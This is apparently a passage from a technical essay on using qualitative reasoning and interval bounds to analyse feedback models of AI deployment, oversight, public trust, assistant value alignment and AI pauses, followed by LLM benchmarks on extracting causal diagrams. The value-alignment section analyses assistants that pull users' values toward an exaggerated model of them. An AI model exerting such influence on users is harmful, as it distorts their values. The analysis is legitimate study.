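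The comparison principle prevents this for a single variable, but not for the loop between deployment and oversight. The upper bound on deployment has to assume the fewest audit teams, and the lower bound has to assume the most. Take the linear version with 0.04*D* new teams a month and suppose every strength is known exactly. The system starts with 4 teams and between 9.5 and 10.5 agencies, close to its resting point. Write *w*ᴅ and *w*ʀ for the gaps between the upper and lower bounds on deployment and oversight. Then

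$$w_D' = 0.5\,w_R, \qquad w_R' = 0.04\,w_D - 0.1\,w_R$$

Here a wider range for oversight widens the range for deployment, even though extra oversight reduces deployment in the model. The gaps between the bounds eventually double every seven months. After five years the bounds on deployment are 269 agencies apart, although only 100 agencies could use the system. By then, real solutions that start within this range are less than 0.06 of an agency apart.

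Kay found the same problem in a model of a chemical reactor, where the bounds stayed narrow for about 20 units of time and then diverged. The qualitative output showed that the concentration could only rise after reaching its minimum. Kay's program used this to stop the bounds from falling after that point, which made the final range much narrower.

#### Adding quantities that keep the bounds together

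Interval bounds can be too wide partly because the set of possible states is rarely a box. Enclosing it in one adds states that the system cannot reach, and each later step carries them forward. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) write in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* that it still prevents interval methods from producing useful bounds in many cases. To reduce it, they track extra combinations of the variables, such as a sum, and use the bounds on these to tighten the others. They proved that with their method, adding more combinations never loosens the tightened bounds.

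For deployment and oversight, the quantity *V* that proved the swings must shrink can serve the same purpose. In this linear version,

$$V = 0.02\,(D-10)^2 + 0.25\,(R-4)^2$$

If the system starts with 4 teams and deployment within half an agency of its resting point, *V* is at most 0.005. Since *V* never rises, deployment stays between 9.5 and 10.5 agencies forever. Without this one extra quantity, the bounds would soon widen until they were useless.

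The signs also show when the widening cannot occur. In the reliance–skill model, the upper bound on reliance and the lower bound on skill depend only on themselves and each other. If only the starting values are uncertain, these two bounds together form an actual solution of the model, so the bounds are as tight as any box can be. Kay notes that this holds for a class of systems that preserve order.

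#### The same method today

Control engineers continue to research ways to bound trajectories, under the name reachability analysis. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that finding exactly which states a system can reach would take infinitely many simulations. Engineers therefore calculate a larger set certain to contain those states. One common method uses an embedding system, which has one equation for each variable's lower bound and one for its upper bound, as in Kay's method.

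In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an embedding system to steer a model racecar. The program generates many sequences of steering and speed commands, bounds where the car could go under each one given disturbances, and rejects any whose bounds include a collision. Calculating the bounds takes about twice as long as simulating a single path. The method cut safety violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation, and the physical model car drove without crashing.

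The car's program predicts only a short distance ahead and restarts from the latest position, so the bounds have little time to widen. The managers of an incident queue could likewise recalculate their bounds after each weekly count. They could also use the same software, because it accepts uncertain inputs that vary within fixed limits. They would write *c*(*B*) as *zB* and let *z* vary between 0.12 and 0.2.

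Changing the coordinates can also reduce wrapping by turning the box to fit the states better. Kay mentions an interval program that rotates its coordinates to follow the solution. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) also changes coordinates before calculating bounds for power systems whose inputs vary within known limits.

### Shrinking or refuting a model with data

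Ordinary model fitting looks for the parameter values that best match the data. *Semi-quantitative system identification* (Kay, Rinner and Kuipers, 2000) presents a program called SQUID that instead removes only the parts of a model that conflict with the data. The paper distinguishes three possible effects of an observation. A count of the backlog after ten weeks can illustrate all three. The queue starts empty, and its arrival rate is constant but unknown.

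| Information about the backlog | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Somewhere between 10 and 50 | None, because the model already implies 17.3 to 46.6 |
| Exactly 30 | Arrivals must be between 5.2 and 6.9 a week, and the backlog settles between 30 and 57.8 |
| Exactly 55 | Refuted |

A count of 55 would fit the alternative model, in which clearing can be as slow as 0.07*B*. The managers would then know that their proof that the queue could not overflow no longer applied, possibly several weeks before the queue filled.

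However, a count can fit the model even when the model is wrong. If 6 reports arrive each week and the teams clear only 0.07*B*, the backlog exceeds a capacity of 80 in week 39. But it stays within the original bounds until week 15, so for more than three months the counts would fit a model that wrongly rules out overflow.

For this reason, a monitoring system called MIMIC follows several models in parallel and can start tracking a suspected fault before the data refute the normal model. Kuipers cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a case in which operators held on to one explanation until it was too late. *Monitoring Piecewise Continuous Behaviors by Refining Semi-Quantitative Trackers* (Rinner and Kuipers, 1999) tests an extended version on simulated data from two connected water tanks whose inflow changed partway through. The data ruled out all but one of the predicted behaviours,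 and measuring more variables narrowed the bounds further. Rinner and Kuipers warn that some faults may still go undetected if the model is too imprecise or the data too noisy.

Kay's work on vacuum pumps for semiconductor manufacturing was also meant to detect faults early. Engineers usually had to wait for the pressure to settle before they could diagnose a fault. A program could use bounding trajectories to look for faults while the pressure was still changing.

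SQUID assumes that measurement errors are random, average out to zero and have a known spread. Incident data can easily violate these assumptions. If staff close reports without reading them, the recorded backlog will be too low every week, and SQUID may reject the correct model. SQUID also uses statistical confidence levels to handle noise, so it has a small chance of rejecting the correct model even when the assumptions hold.

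### Possible outcomes without probabilities

The backlog settles between 20 and 66.7 reports, but the calculation doesn't show whether 40 is more likely than 66. The backlog reaches the upper end only if reports arrive at the fastest rate and are cleared at the slowest. That combination may be very unlikely, or it may be common if a staff shortage both causes more incidents and slows the audits.

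Kuipers lists the use of probability distributions as an open research problem, and Kay and colleagues wrote that a version of SQUID based on Bayesian probability would be "a major contribution". Refutation works because an interval excludes every value outside it. A bell curve gives every range of values some probability, so a program could rarely rule out a behaviour and would have to calculate each one's probability instead.

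Berleant and Kuipers describe a partial solution that bounds the probabilities. It divides a distribution into bars, each with an interval and a probability, and runs Q3 on every bar. Suppose the managers consider arrivals of 4–5, 5–6, 6–7 and 7–8 a week equally likely, and clearing can be as slow as 0.07*B. Overflow requires more than 5.6 arrivals a week, so it is impossible in the lowest bar. In the other three it is possible but not certain, because the teams may clear reports much faster. The probability of overflow is therefore between 0 and 75%.

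Better information about the teams would narrow this range. If capacity were exactly 80 and clearing lay between 0.07*B* and 0.08*B*, the teams could clear at most 6.4 reports a week at capacity. Overflow would then be certain in the highest bar, and the overall probability of overflow would be between 25% and 75%.

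## What survives of published AI feedback models when only signs are kept

Published models of AI and society usually include numbers, which are usually guesses. A finding that still holds when only the signs are kept doesn't depend on those guesses.

No one seems to have published a run of a qualitative simulator on an AI deployment loop. The International Workshop on Qualitative Reasoning's *Qualitative Reasoning 2026 at IJCAI, Bremen* (2026) lists twelve accepted papers, and the only one with qualitative simulation in its title is about fault detection. The nearest candidate, from the previous year's programme (QR2025, 2025), is *A Prototype Algorithm for Epistemic-Qualitative Reasoning Simulation* (Liza, 2025), which simulates a human and a generative AI system that share a goal but disagree about which action will achieve it. Over four time steps, each keeps choosing its own action,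 and the program reports a high risk every time. Neither side revises its causal beliefs, so there is no feedback loop, and the program follows one course of events instead of listing all possible ones.

The sign-only readings of the three 2026 models discussed here are therefore not their authors' own, and nobody has checked them independently.

### Public trust and AI controversies

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, ask whether public trust recovers after a controversy about AI in government, such as an unfair allocation of health care. Their model advances in steps:

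$$T_{t+1} = AW\,T_t + (I-A)\,T_1 + B\,S_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = \mu + \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,t-i}\,(\alpha T_i + \beta S_i)$$

*T* lists each person's trust, and *S* lists how much controversy each person perceives. A person's new trust is a weighted average of other people's trust and their own initial trust *T*₁, minus the damage from controversy, which enters through the negative entries of *B*. *W* records who listens to whom, and *A* records how much each person listens. Controversy starts from a baseline *μ*. Trust adds to it with strength *α*, because a trusted system attracts more attention, and earlier controversy adds to it with strength *β*. The public remembers a share *γ* of all this from one step to the next.

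In simulations with five people, the outcome depended mainly on *γ* + *β*. With *γ* = 0.5, trust recovered if *β* was below about 0.50. With *β* = 0.3, it recovered if *γ* was below about 0.70. Above these limits, the system moved away from its resting point without oscillating.

To find the signs, suppose everyone is alike and their trust moves together. Write *τ* and *h* for the deviations of trust and remembered controversy from their resting values, *a* for how much people listen to one another, and *b* for the damage that a unit of controversy does to trust. Then

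$$\tau_{t+1} = a\,\tau_t - b\,h_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = \alpha\,\tau_t + (\gamma+\beta)\,h_t$$

Subtracting the old value from the new one gives the change per step:

| | Effect of trust | Effect of controversy |
|---|---|---|
| **On the change in trust** | −(1 − *a*), negative | −*b*, negative |
| **On the change in controversy** | *α*, positive | *γ* + *β* − 1, undetermined |

At each step, the public forgets a share 1 − *γ* of past controversy, while existing controversy generates new controversy at a rate *β*. The signs of these two effects don't show which is stronger, so the net effect of controversy on itself could be positive or negative. A modeller who keeps only the signs therefore loses the main finding. Adding the assumption that *β* < 1 − *γ* recovers most of it. A modeller could investigate this assumption without estimating either number precisely, for example by checking whether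 media coverage of a scandal fades when nothing new happens.

#### Reacting a step late

With that ordering, every sign in the table is known. A QDE describes continuous change, so the modeller would write

$$\tau' = -(1-a)\,\tau - b\,h, \qquad h' = \alpha\,\tau - (1-\gamma-\beta)\,h$$

The trace is negative and the determinant is positive for any positive *α* and *b*, so a disturbance dies out no matter how strongly trust and controversy affect each other.

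The original model behaves differently. When trust and controversy swing, Lai and colleagues show that each step multiplies the size of the swings by a factor whose square is

$$a(\gamma+\beta) + \alpha b$$

If *a* = 0.7, *γ* + *β* = 0.9 and the coupling *αb* = 0.5, the square of the swings' growth factor per step is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.13. The swings therefore grow by 6% a step and double about every 11 steps. In the continuous version with the same numbers, they shrink by 18% a step.

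| Coupling *αb* | Squared growth factor in the original | Growth factor per step in the original | Growth factor per step in the continuous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.655 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The two versions agree when coupling is weak and diverge as it gets stronger. In the original, people respond to the previous step's controversy, and controversy depends on the previous step's trust, even if both have since changed. If both effects are strong, these delayed corrections overshoot. The swings would shrink if everyone reacted at least once every three quarters of a step, with the same strength of response per unit of time.

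A coupling of 0.5 is far outside the range that Lai and colleagues tested. Their strongest coupling was 0.025, and instability in this example begins at about 15 times that. They do say that a large enough *α* destabilises the system. They haven't calibrated the model against data, so we don't know which row of the table is closest to reality.

Other models that advance in steps have the same problem. Signs alone can guarantee their stability only if they contain no loops. Multiplying every effect by the same large number leaves the signs unchanged but multiplies the growth factor per step by that number, so any loop that carries a disturbance around can be made to amplify it. *Sign properties of Metzler matrices with applications* (2015) proves this for models without negative effects. *Unifying matrix stability concepts with a view to applications* (2019) therefore defines the step-by-step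 counterpart of sign stability by the sizes of the effects instead of their signs.

QSIM's coverage guarantee doesn't help here either, because it applies only to ordinary differential equations. QSIM could correctly prove that every swing dies out in a differential equation version of a model, while the swings in the original model still grow.

A modeller can put the delay back by adding a variable. Let *N* be the amount of controversy that people have heard about so far, which catches up with the true amount after an average delay of *L* steps:

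$$N' = \frac{h-N}{L}, \qquad \tau' = -(1-a)\,\tau - b\,N$$

The loop now passes through three variables, so the signs no longer guarantee stability. With a coupling of 0.5 and the other numbers as before, swings grow if the average delay is between 1.2 and 27 steps. A delay longer than that smooths the swings out before people react to them. The extra variable widens the envelope, but the envelope now includes the growing swings that the two-variable version wrongly excluded.

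Both two-variable versions preserve the order of turning points. If trust and controversy oscillate, trust peaks before controversy, just as deployment peaked before oversight.

#### What the other findings need

Lai and colleagues report several more results, which differ in how much they depend on numbers.

| Finding | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A larger *α* lowers trust and raises controversy in the long run | Signs, if everyone is alike and the resting point is stable |
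| The shape of the social network barely affects stability | Limits on the parameters |
| The level of trust has no effect on stability | Linear equations |
| Two groups in an echo chamber end up 0.11 apart in trust, against 0.01 in a random network | Numbers |

The first result follows from the long-run response formula, because a larger *α* acts like a steady push on controversy.

For the second, Lai and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every network, provided that *γ* + *β* exceeds the largest individual susceptibility by a certain margin. Under the bound, the growth factor in one set of simulations could differ from 0.85 by up to 0.019, but the actual difference was at most 0.0012 across random, echo-chamber and star-shaped networks. Like the interval bounds on the incident backlog, this bound needs ranges but no exact values.

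The third result is only partly robust. In the model, initial trust and baseline controversy enter only as added constants, so they move the resting point without changing how the system responds to a disturbance. Lai and colleagues conclude that a highly trusted system can be fragile and a distrusted one stable. Their equations show that both are possible, so both possibilities survive when only the signs are kept. But M+ functions can have different slopes at different levels of trust, so stability may depend on that level, and a large enough shock may prevent recovery, which cannot happen in the linear model.

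Lai and colleagues measure trust on a scale from 0 to 2. With *γ* = 0.5 and *β* between 0.497 and the stability boundary at about 0.501, the system converges, but to trust values outside that scale. Someone who checked only the growth factor would call this system stable, whereas a QDE with landmarks at 0 and 2 would list leaving the scale as a separate outcome.

### Users' values and personal assistants

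A second model has the opposite problem, because the original is always stable but its signs don't show this. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, work at Google DeepMind and study what happens when people use assistants that have learned their values. Social conditions change, and people need to adapt, but the assistant's picture of them is always somewhat out of date. For one user and one assistant, the equations are

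$$V' = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad M' = \lambda(V-M)$$

*V* is the user's values, *M* is the assistant's model of them, and *E* is the values that would best suit current conditions. All three are vectors, but the equations treat each dimension separately, so we can treat each variable as a single number. The user learns from experience at a rate *w*, and the assistant learns about the user at a rate *λ*. The assistant also pulls the user's values towards its model of them with strength *α*. Tomašev and colleagues call this "alignment strength", but acknowledge that it could equally be called influence.

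They prove that the system is stable for all positive parameters, also when many users influence one another. For one pair, the trace is −(*α* + *w* + *λ*) and the determinant is

$$(\alpha+w)\lambda - \alpha\lambda = w\lambda$$

The trace is negative and the determinant positive, so any disturbance dies out.

#### Why the signs are not enough

Each variable slows its own growth and raises the other, so the loop between them is reinforcing. For a general model with these signs, the determinant is one positive product minus another, so it could be negative. The proof works because *α* appears in both products and cancels.

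The terms no longer cancel if the assistant pulls the user towards an exaggerated picture, *cM* instead of *M*, where *c* is above 1 and all values are measured from *E*. The signs are the same, but the determinant is now *λ*(*w* − *α*(*c* − 1)). Tomašev and colleagues set *α* to 0.1 and *w* to 0.05 in most of their simulations, which would make the determinant negative if *c* were above 1.5. An assistant that exaggerated the user's distance from *E* by more than half would then drive the user further and further away from it.

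A sign pattern is therefore too weak to describe this model, but a QDE can contain more than a sign pattern. Kuipers's "add" constraint can define the difference *M* − *V* as a separate variable. The modeller can then make the assistant's pull an M+ function of that difference, with the pair (0 0) recording that the pull is zero when *M* equals *V*. The user's learning and the assistant's learning take the same form.

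Stability now follows without any numbers. If *E* stays fixed, the range that *V*, *M* and *E* span never widens. When *V* is at the top of the range, both pulls draw it down. When *M* is at the top, it can only fall towards *V*. The reverse holds at the bottom. The system therefore comes to rest only when all three values coincide. The argument also holds if *α* and *λ* vary over time, as long as both stay positive. Tomašev and colleagues propose such a version, in which the assistant weakens its pull when the user has fallen behind.

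#### Stable but slow

Suppose conditions change suddenly while the user and the assistant are both at the old optimum. The user starts to move first and the assistant follows. The user's values cannot turn back on the way, because at any moment when *V*′ was zero,

$$V'' = \alpha M' > 0$$

and a positive rate that has just fallen to zero cannot be increasing. The two values therefore approach the new optimum without overshooting or turning, for all positive parameters. This is the only behaviour that fits the QDE.

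Tomašev and colleagues, however, are mainly worried about how long the approach takes. The next table follows one pair with *w* = 0.05. Its last column is for conditions that keep changing at a constant rate.

| Assistant's pull *α* | Assistant's learning rate *λ* | Steps to close 90% of the gap after a sudden change | Steps behind steadily changing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 46 | 20 |
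| 0.1 | 0.1 | 98 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 287 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 93 | 40 |

Tomašev and colleagues describe the users with *α* = 0.5 as trapped in one simulation, where a large shock occurs 120 steps before the end. According to the equations for a single pair, such users would have closed 63% of the gap by the end and would still be closing it. With *α* = 0.1 they would have closed 94%. In this model, then, lock-in is a slow recovery or a permanent lag, rather than the second end state it was for reliance and skill. Because QSIM doesn't record durations, its output would not show the danger.

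#### The lag behind a moving environment

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. Suppose *E* moves at a constant speed *v*. Once the lags have settled, *V* and *M* move at speed *v* too. The assistant's equation then gives

$$\lambda(V-M) = v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V-M = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

The assistant pulls the user back with a force of *αv*/*λ*. To move at speed *v* anyway, the user has to learn fast enough to make up for this:

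$$w(E-V) = v + \frac{\alpha v}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E-V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Tomašev and colleagues write the same quantity as (*α* + *λ*)*v*/(*λw*). Dividing it by *v* gives the lag in steps. They developed their theory with Google's Gemini model and then verified it.

Keeping only the signs preserves the direction of each effect. An assistant always adds to the lag, a stronger pull adds more, and an assistant that learns faster adds less. The distance between user and assistant, *v*/*λ*, doesn't depend on the strength of the pull, *α*. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant less when it misjudges their values, so a stronger pull doesn't reduce use in the long run. They call this a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

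The signs also allow an outcome that the linear equations exclude, in which the gap grows forever. In the linear model, the rate at which people learn rises without limit as the gap widens. But people might be able to learn at no more than 0.003 units per step, for example at a rate of 0.003*x*/(*x* + 0.06) for a gap of *x*. For small gaps this is about 0.05*x*, as before. If conditions change at 0.002 per step, a user without an assistant keeps up, with a steady gap of 0.12. With an assistant for which *α* = *λ* = 0.1, keeping up would require learning at 0.004 per step, which is above the limit. The user's values end up moving at only 0.0015 per step, so the gap keeps growing. To rule this out, a modeller would have to assume that people can learn fast enough, just as the HOLD landmark relied on the assumption that enough audit teams could halt deployment.

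Delay can change the conclusion here as well. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an assistant that adjusts rapidly might cause oscillation. Their continuous equations cannot oscillate for a fixed *E*, but their simulations advance in steps. A step version with *α* = *λ* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.5 oscillates, overshooting in alternate directions by 8% more each time. The usual settings are far from the region where this happens.

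#### When the stable state is a bad one

Users who influence one another can settle somewhere that suits none of them. Suppose two groups have optimal values of +1 and −1, and each is drawn towards the other with strength *w*ₛ. The first group settles at

$$\frac{w}{w+2w_s}$$

and the second at the corresponding negative value. If learning and social influence are equally strong, these are +1/3 and −1/3. As social influence gets stronger, both groups approach zero. The signs imply that each group ends up between its own optimum and the other's, but how close to the middle depends on the ratio of the two strengths.

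Tomašev and colleagues point out that this compromise is stable. A group that moved back towards its own optimum would drift away from it again, so the compromise is hard to leave.

In another extension, institutions follow the population's values at a rate *κ*, and outside forces alone would change conditions at speed *v*₀. The long-run speed of change is then

$$\frac{v_0}{1+\frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

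If *κ* equals *w*, society changes at half the speed of the outside forces when there are no assistants, at a third when *α* = *λ*, and at a seventh when *α* is five times *λ*. The signs and the differences imply the slowdown but not its size. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that slowing a harmful change could also protect people.

### Pausing AI development

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a larger model that the group built at the research programme AI Safety Camp in 2026. In the model, AI capability speeds up its own development. It also causes harms, which lead to public grievance and then to regulation that limits capability. Industry lobbying weakens the regulation, and activism strengthens it. The group scaled every variable from 0 to 1 and used the simulation mainly to check whether its causal assumptions made sense together.

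The full diagram contains both reinforcing and balancing loops. The theorems about loop signs therefore exclude neither several end states nor lasting oscillation.

A smaller model by the same group gives a much sharper result. It has a capacity that feeds on itself and a limiter that grows in response. The outcome depends on two rates: how fast capacity accelerates, and how fast the gap between capacity and limiter turns into new limits. If the second rate is higher, capacity levels off. If they are equal, capacity grows in a straight line, and if the second is lower, it grows exponentially. WillPetillo and colleagues state the rule in words. A simple pair of equations that reproduces it is

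$$C' = a(C-L), \qquad L' = k(C-L)$$

where *C* is capacity and *L* the limiter. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap *x* = *C* − *L*:

$$x' = (a-k)\,x$$

Capacity grows at the rate *ax*, so the gap shrinks if *k* is larger than *a*, stays constant if they are equal, and grows if *k* is smaller. As with the assistant's pull, the difference matters because both equations contain the same gap. From the signs alone, a modeller couldn't tell that the outcome depends only on how *k* compares with *a*.

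#### Levelling off too late

Where capacity levels off also matters to someone who wants to pause AI. On the group's scale, a capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence (AGI), so 1 is a natural landmark. Suppose *a* is 0.2 per year, capability starts at 0.2, and there are no limits yet.

| Response rate *k* per year | Course of capability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Grows exponentially and reaches 1 after 11 years |
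| 0.2 | Grows in a straight line and reaches 1 after 20 years |
| 0.22 | Reaches 1 after 26 years and levels off at 2.2 |
| 0.4 | Levels off at 0.4 |

In the third row the ordering is favourable, but regulation still stops capability growth too late. Capability stays below 1 in this example only if *k* exceeds 0.25. With the landmark included, a favourable ordering therefore allows capability to level off below AGI, exactly at it, or after passing it.

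If the two responses are unspecified M+ functions of the gap, the ordering may not guarantee that capacity levels off. For example, if the gap is *x*, capacity could grow at the rate *x* and the limiter at the rate *x* + *x*², which is faster for every positive gap. Starting from a gap of 1, the gap after *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*), and capacity has grown by ln(1 + *t*), which has no upper limit. This happens because the limiter's advantage shrinks too quickly as the gap closes. Capacity must level off if the limiter always grows faster by some fixed percentage.

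#### A second ordering for delay

WillPetillo and colleagues stress that each step from a new capability to regulation involves losses and delays. Losses lower *k*, but the two equations have no place for a delay. Let *P* be the regulation in preparation, and let it take effect at a rate *u*, so that the average delay is 1/*u* years:

$$C' = a(C-L), \qquad P' = k(C-L) - uP, \qquad L' = uP$$

For the gap and the regulation in preparation, the trace is *a* − *u* and the determinant is *u*(*k* − *a*). The gap closes only if both *k* and *u* are larger than *a*. With *a* = 0.2, the average delay has to be shorter than five years.

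The following cases all have *k* = 0.4, twice the rate at which capacity accelerates:

| Average delay | Course of capability |
|---|---|
| None | Levels off at 0.40 |
| 2 years | Peaks at 0.45 after 9 years and settles at 0.40 |
| 10 years | Peaks at 1.4 after 18 years, then swings more and more widely |

Capability falls after each peak because the equations let strict limits reverse it, which may be unrealistic. The ratio of *k* to *a* is the same in every row, so the ratio alone no longer decides the outcome. WillPetillo and colleagues suggest that modest transparency laws could matter more than they appear to if they help governments respond faster. In the extended model, a law that only cut the delay from ten years to two would keep capability below 1.

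## Whether the signs and the structure can be trusted

The coverage guarantee applies only to equations that match the model. If real institutions don't behave like any of those equations, the envelope can exclude what happens, and nothing in the output will show the error. The links in a model of AI deployment often rest on argument alone, whereas engineers can check a model of a water tank against a real tank.

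### What the guarantee takes for granted

A model must include everything relevant, which Kuipers calls the closed-world assumption. The deployment–oversight model leaves out employees who switch to a free chatbot after their agency gives up the official system, so it would show complete withdrawal even though incidents continued. An omission can also change whether a model is stable, as leaving out the time needed to set up an audit team did. Other omissions make little difference. Lai and colleagues first assumed a fixed baseline of controversy in their model of public trust, then let the baseline rise with trust. Across the strengths they tried for this effect, the growth factor per step only moved from 0.8999 to 0.8981.

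Each effect must also keep its sign over the whole range that the constraint covers. An M+ response to incidents means that the ninetieth agency still adds to oversight, as the first did. But a company with ninety agencies as customers may have much more influence over lawmakers than it had with ten, and could use it to weaken oversight.

QSIM assumes that variables change continuously, but AI deployments often change in jumps. A company can replace the model behind its product overnight, which may alter the incident rate at every agency at once. QSIM can represent a jump only if the modeller anticipates it and specifies when it occurs and what follows. In one of Kuipers's examples, the second of two connected tanks bursts when it overfills, and the simulation switches to a model in which all the water drains away.

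The original model also assumes constant demand, so it excludes outside shocks. The linear version, with 0.04*D* new teams a month, is at rest with 10 agencies and 4 audit teams. If a budget crisis then stops all new demand, the teams keep reversing deployments and the last agency withdraws after five and a half months. The proof with *V* rules out withdrawal from this state only for constant demand.

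Finally, people must not change the rules in response to the forecast. Some reactions to a forecast are harmless because the modeller can write them into the equations. Suppose governments correctly predict the growth of deployment and set up extra teams in proportion to it, with strength *k*:

$$R' = q(D) + kD' - s(R) = q(D) - \big[s(R) + k(p(R)-G)\big]$$

The expression in square brackets still rises with *R*, so it acts like a new lapsing function. The resting point stays where it was, the turning points keep their order and the swings die out faster. This would not apply if a legislature read that deployment was going to settle harmlessly and abolished the audits, because no function in the model describes that response.

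### The cost of one wrong sign

The original model assumes that more deployment leads to more oversight. Suppose instead that the company gains political influence as it gains customers, so new audit teams form more slowly when deployment is high. Write *q*′ for the steepness of that decline. Near a resting point, the deviations of deployment and oversight then follow

$$d' = -p'r, \qquad r' = -q'd - s'r$$

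Flipping one sign changes the determinant from *p*′*q*′ to −*p*′*q*′, so a resting point that was stable for all strengths becomes unstable for all strengths.

| | Deployment raises oversight | Deployment lowers oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop** | Balancing | Reinforcing |
| **Resting point** | Always stable | Always unstable |
| **Repeated swings** | Possible, but they shrink | Impossible |
| **First to turn after launch** | Deployment | Either |

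For example, if restraint and lapsing stay linear but teams form at a rate of 8/(*D* + 10) a month, the resting point is still 10 agencies and 4 teams. If one more agency then joins, all 100 have the system about ten years later, but if one leaves, the last agency drops it after a little over three years.

Oversight peaks at 3.5 audit teams 20 months after launch, while deployment is still growing. By the time deployment reaches saturation, after about nine years, roughly one team is left. In the original model, oversight provably never falls before deployment has fallen. The proof is valid, but it assumes that deployment's effect on oversight is positive.

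A wrong sign can also cause a false alarm. The reliance–skill model assumes that using an AI assistant erodes unaided skill. With *a* = 2 and *n* = 4, this locks the profession into either high reliance or high skill. If use instead builds skill, so that skill grows at the rate 2*X*⁴/(1 + *X*⁴), the loop is balancing. The determinant at (1, 1) changes from −3 to 5, that point becomes stable, and the other two resting points disappear.

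### Signs that differ between settings

The sign of AI use's effect on skill may depend on the setting. For example, pupils might learn more at a school where teachers build their lessons around an AI tutor, while university students who have the same tutor write their assignments might learn less.

A single arrow from "AI tutoring" to "learning" would have the wrong sign for either the school or the university, so the two would need separate models.

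Even within one setting, a clear trial result wouldn't justify an M+ constraint, which requires learning to rise with every increase in use. A trial usually measures the average difference between students with and without access. If light use raised test scores by 6 points and heavy use lowered them by 2, the average gain in a trial with equal numbers of light and heavy users would be 2 points.

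### A sign chosen by convention

Sometimes a sign isn't based on any measurement. Lai and colleagues call their plus sign from trust to controversy "a modeling choice rather than an empirical commitment". One could equally argue that trust reduces controversy, because people who distrust a system look harder for its failures.

Lai and colleagues point out that reversing both signs in the loop changes nothing important, because it only relabels trust as distrust. Reversing one sign is a real change. If everyone is alike, and trust reduces controversy with strength *α*, the largest growth factor per step is

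$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a+\gamma+\beta+\sqrt{(a-\gamma-\beta)^2+4\alpha b}\right)$$

With the earlier values *a* = 0.7 and *γ* + *β* = 0.9, and a coupling *αb* of 0.025, this factor is 0.987. A disturbance takes 53 steps to halve, compared with about three under the original sign. Trust never recovers if the coupling exceeds 0.03, whereas with the original sign the system stays stable until the coupling reaches 0.37.

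### Extracting signs from text

A modeller without suitable trials can take the signs from reports or interviews, but people don't always interpret these sources the same way. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, note that a plus sign often confuses novices when both quantities fall. "Fewer audits lead to fewer suspensions" describes a plus link, even though neither quantity increases.

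The choice of variables also depends on who reads the source text. In *The Agentic Leash* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and a person each drew a diagram from the same paragraph about misinformation and AI. Gemini's diagram had five variables and six links, while the person's had four variables and five links.

People are much more reliable when they only have to copy a finished diagram. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025), a second annotator recopied 37 published diagrams. The two versions agreed on almost all of the 879 arrows, with 22 missing and 5 extra. The task did not involve signs or interpretation.

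#### Tests with invented words

Schoenberg and colleagues tested whether language models can translate explicit statements into signed links. They wrote 24 short texts with nonsense nouns, so that the models' training data couldn't supply the answers. Every sentence had a form like "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are". To pass, a model had to identify every link with the right sign and add no others.

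The 11 models passed 141 of 264 attempts, or 53%. Of the 123 failures, 60 involved only wrong signs. GPT-4o found every link but failed 14 of the 24 texts, each time because it gave a minus sign to a link in which both quantities fell. GPT-4.5-preview and o1 passed all 24.

Newer models do better on these texts. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, report pass rates of 83% to 100% for seven models from Google and Anthropic.

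#### Tests with real subjects

The same seven models did badly when the texts described real situations, such as a pandemic or a change within an organisation. For each of three tests, experts had listed the variables and links that any good diagram should contain. Four models passed one test and three passed none. One missing link or wrong sign was enough to fail a test, so these scores don't show how many signs were wrong. When the models were asked to build full simulation models instead of diagrams, they passed one or two of the three tests.

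In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) ran tests from the same project on more models. The best result on real-world reasoning was two out of three. When the instructions limited the diagram's size, locally run models added unwanted links 49% of the time and cloud models 33%. All the models struggled with a text in which one thing affected another through an unstated intermediate step.

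Missing links are an even bigger problem in long documents. Saklad and colleagues collected 292 academic papers that contained a causal loop diagram, removed the diagrams, and asked ten models to reconstruct them. The average paper had about 40,000 characters, and the average diagram had 37 links. The test didn't score the links' signs. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.5, drew links that mostly had support in the paper or its diagram (a precision of 0.85), but it recovered only about 30% of the original links, weighted by importance.

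A diagram with so many gaps is a poor basis for the closed-world assumption, because one missing link can remove a whole feedback loop. All these tests predate the models released in late 2026, which may do better. For simple structures, however, Liu and Keith (2025) found in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation* that language models with carefully designed prompts could match the quality of experts' diagrams.

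#### Checking the signs one by one

Even a low error rate per link adds up. If each sign in a 37-link diagram has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 53%.

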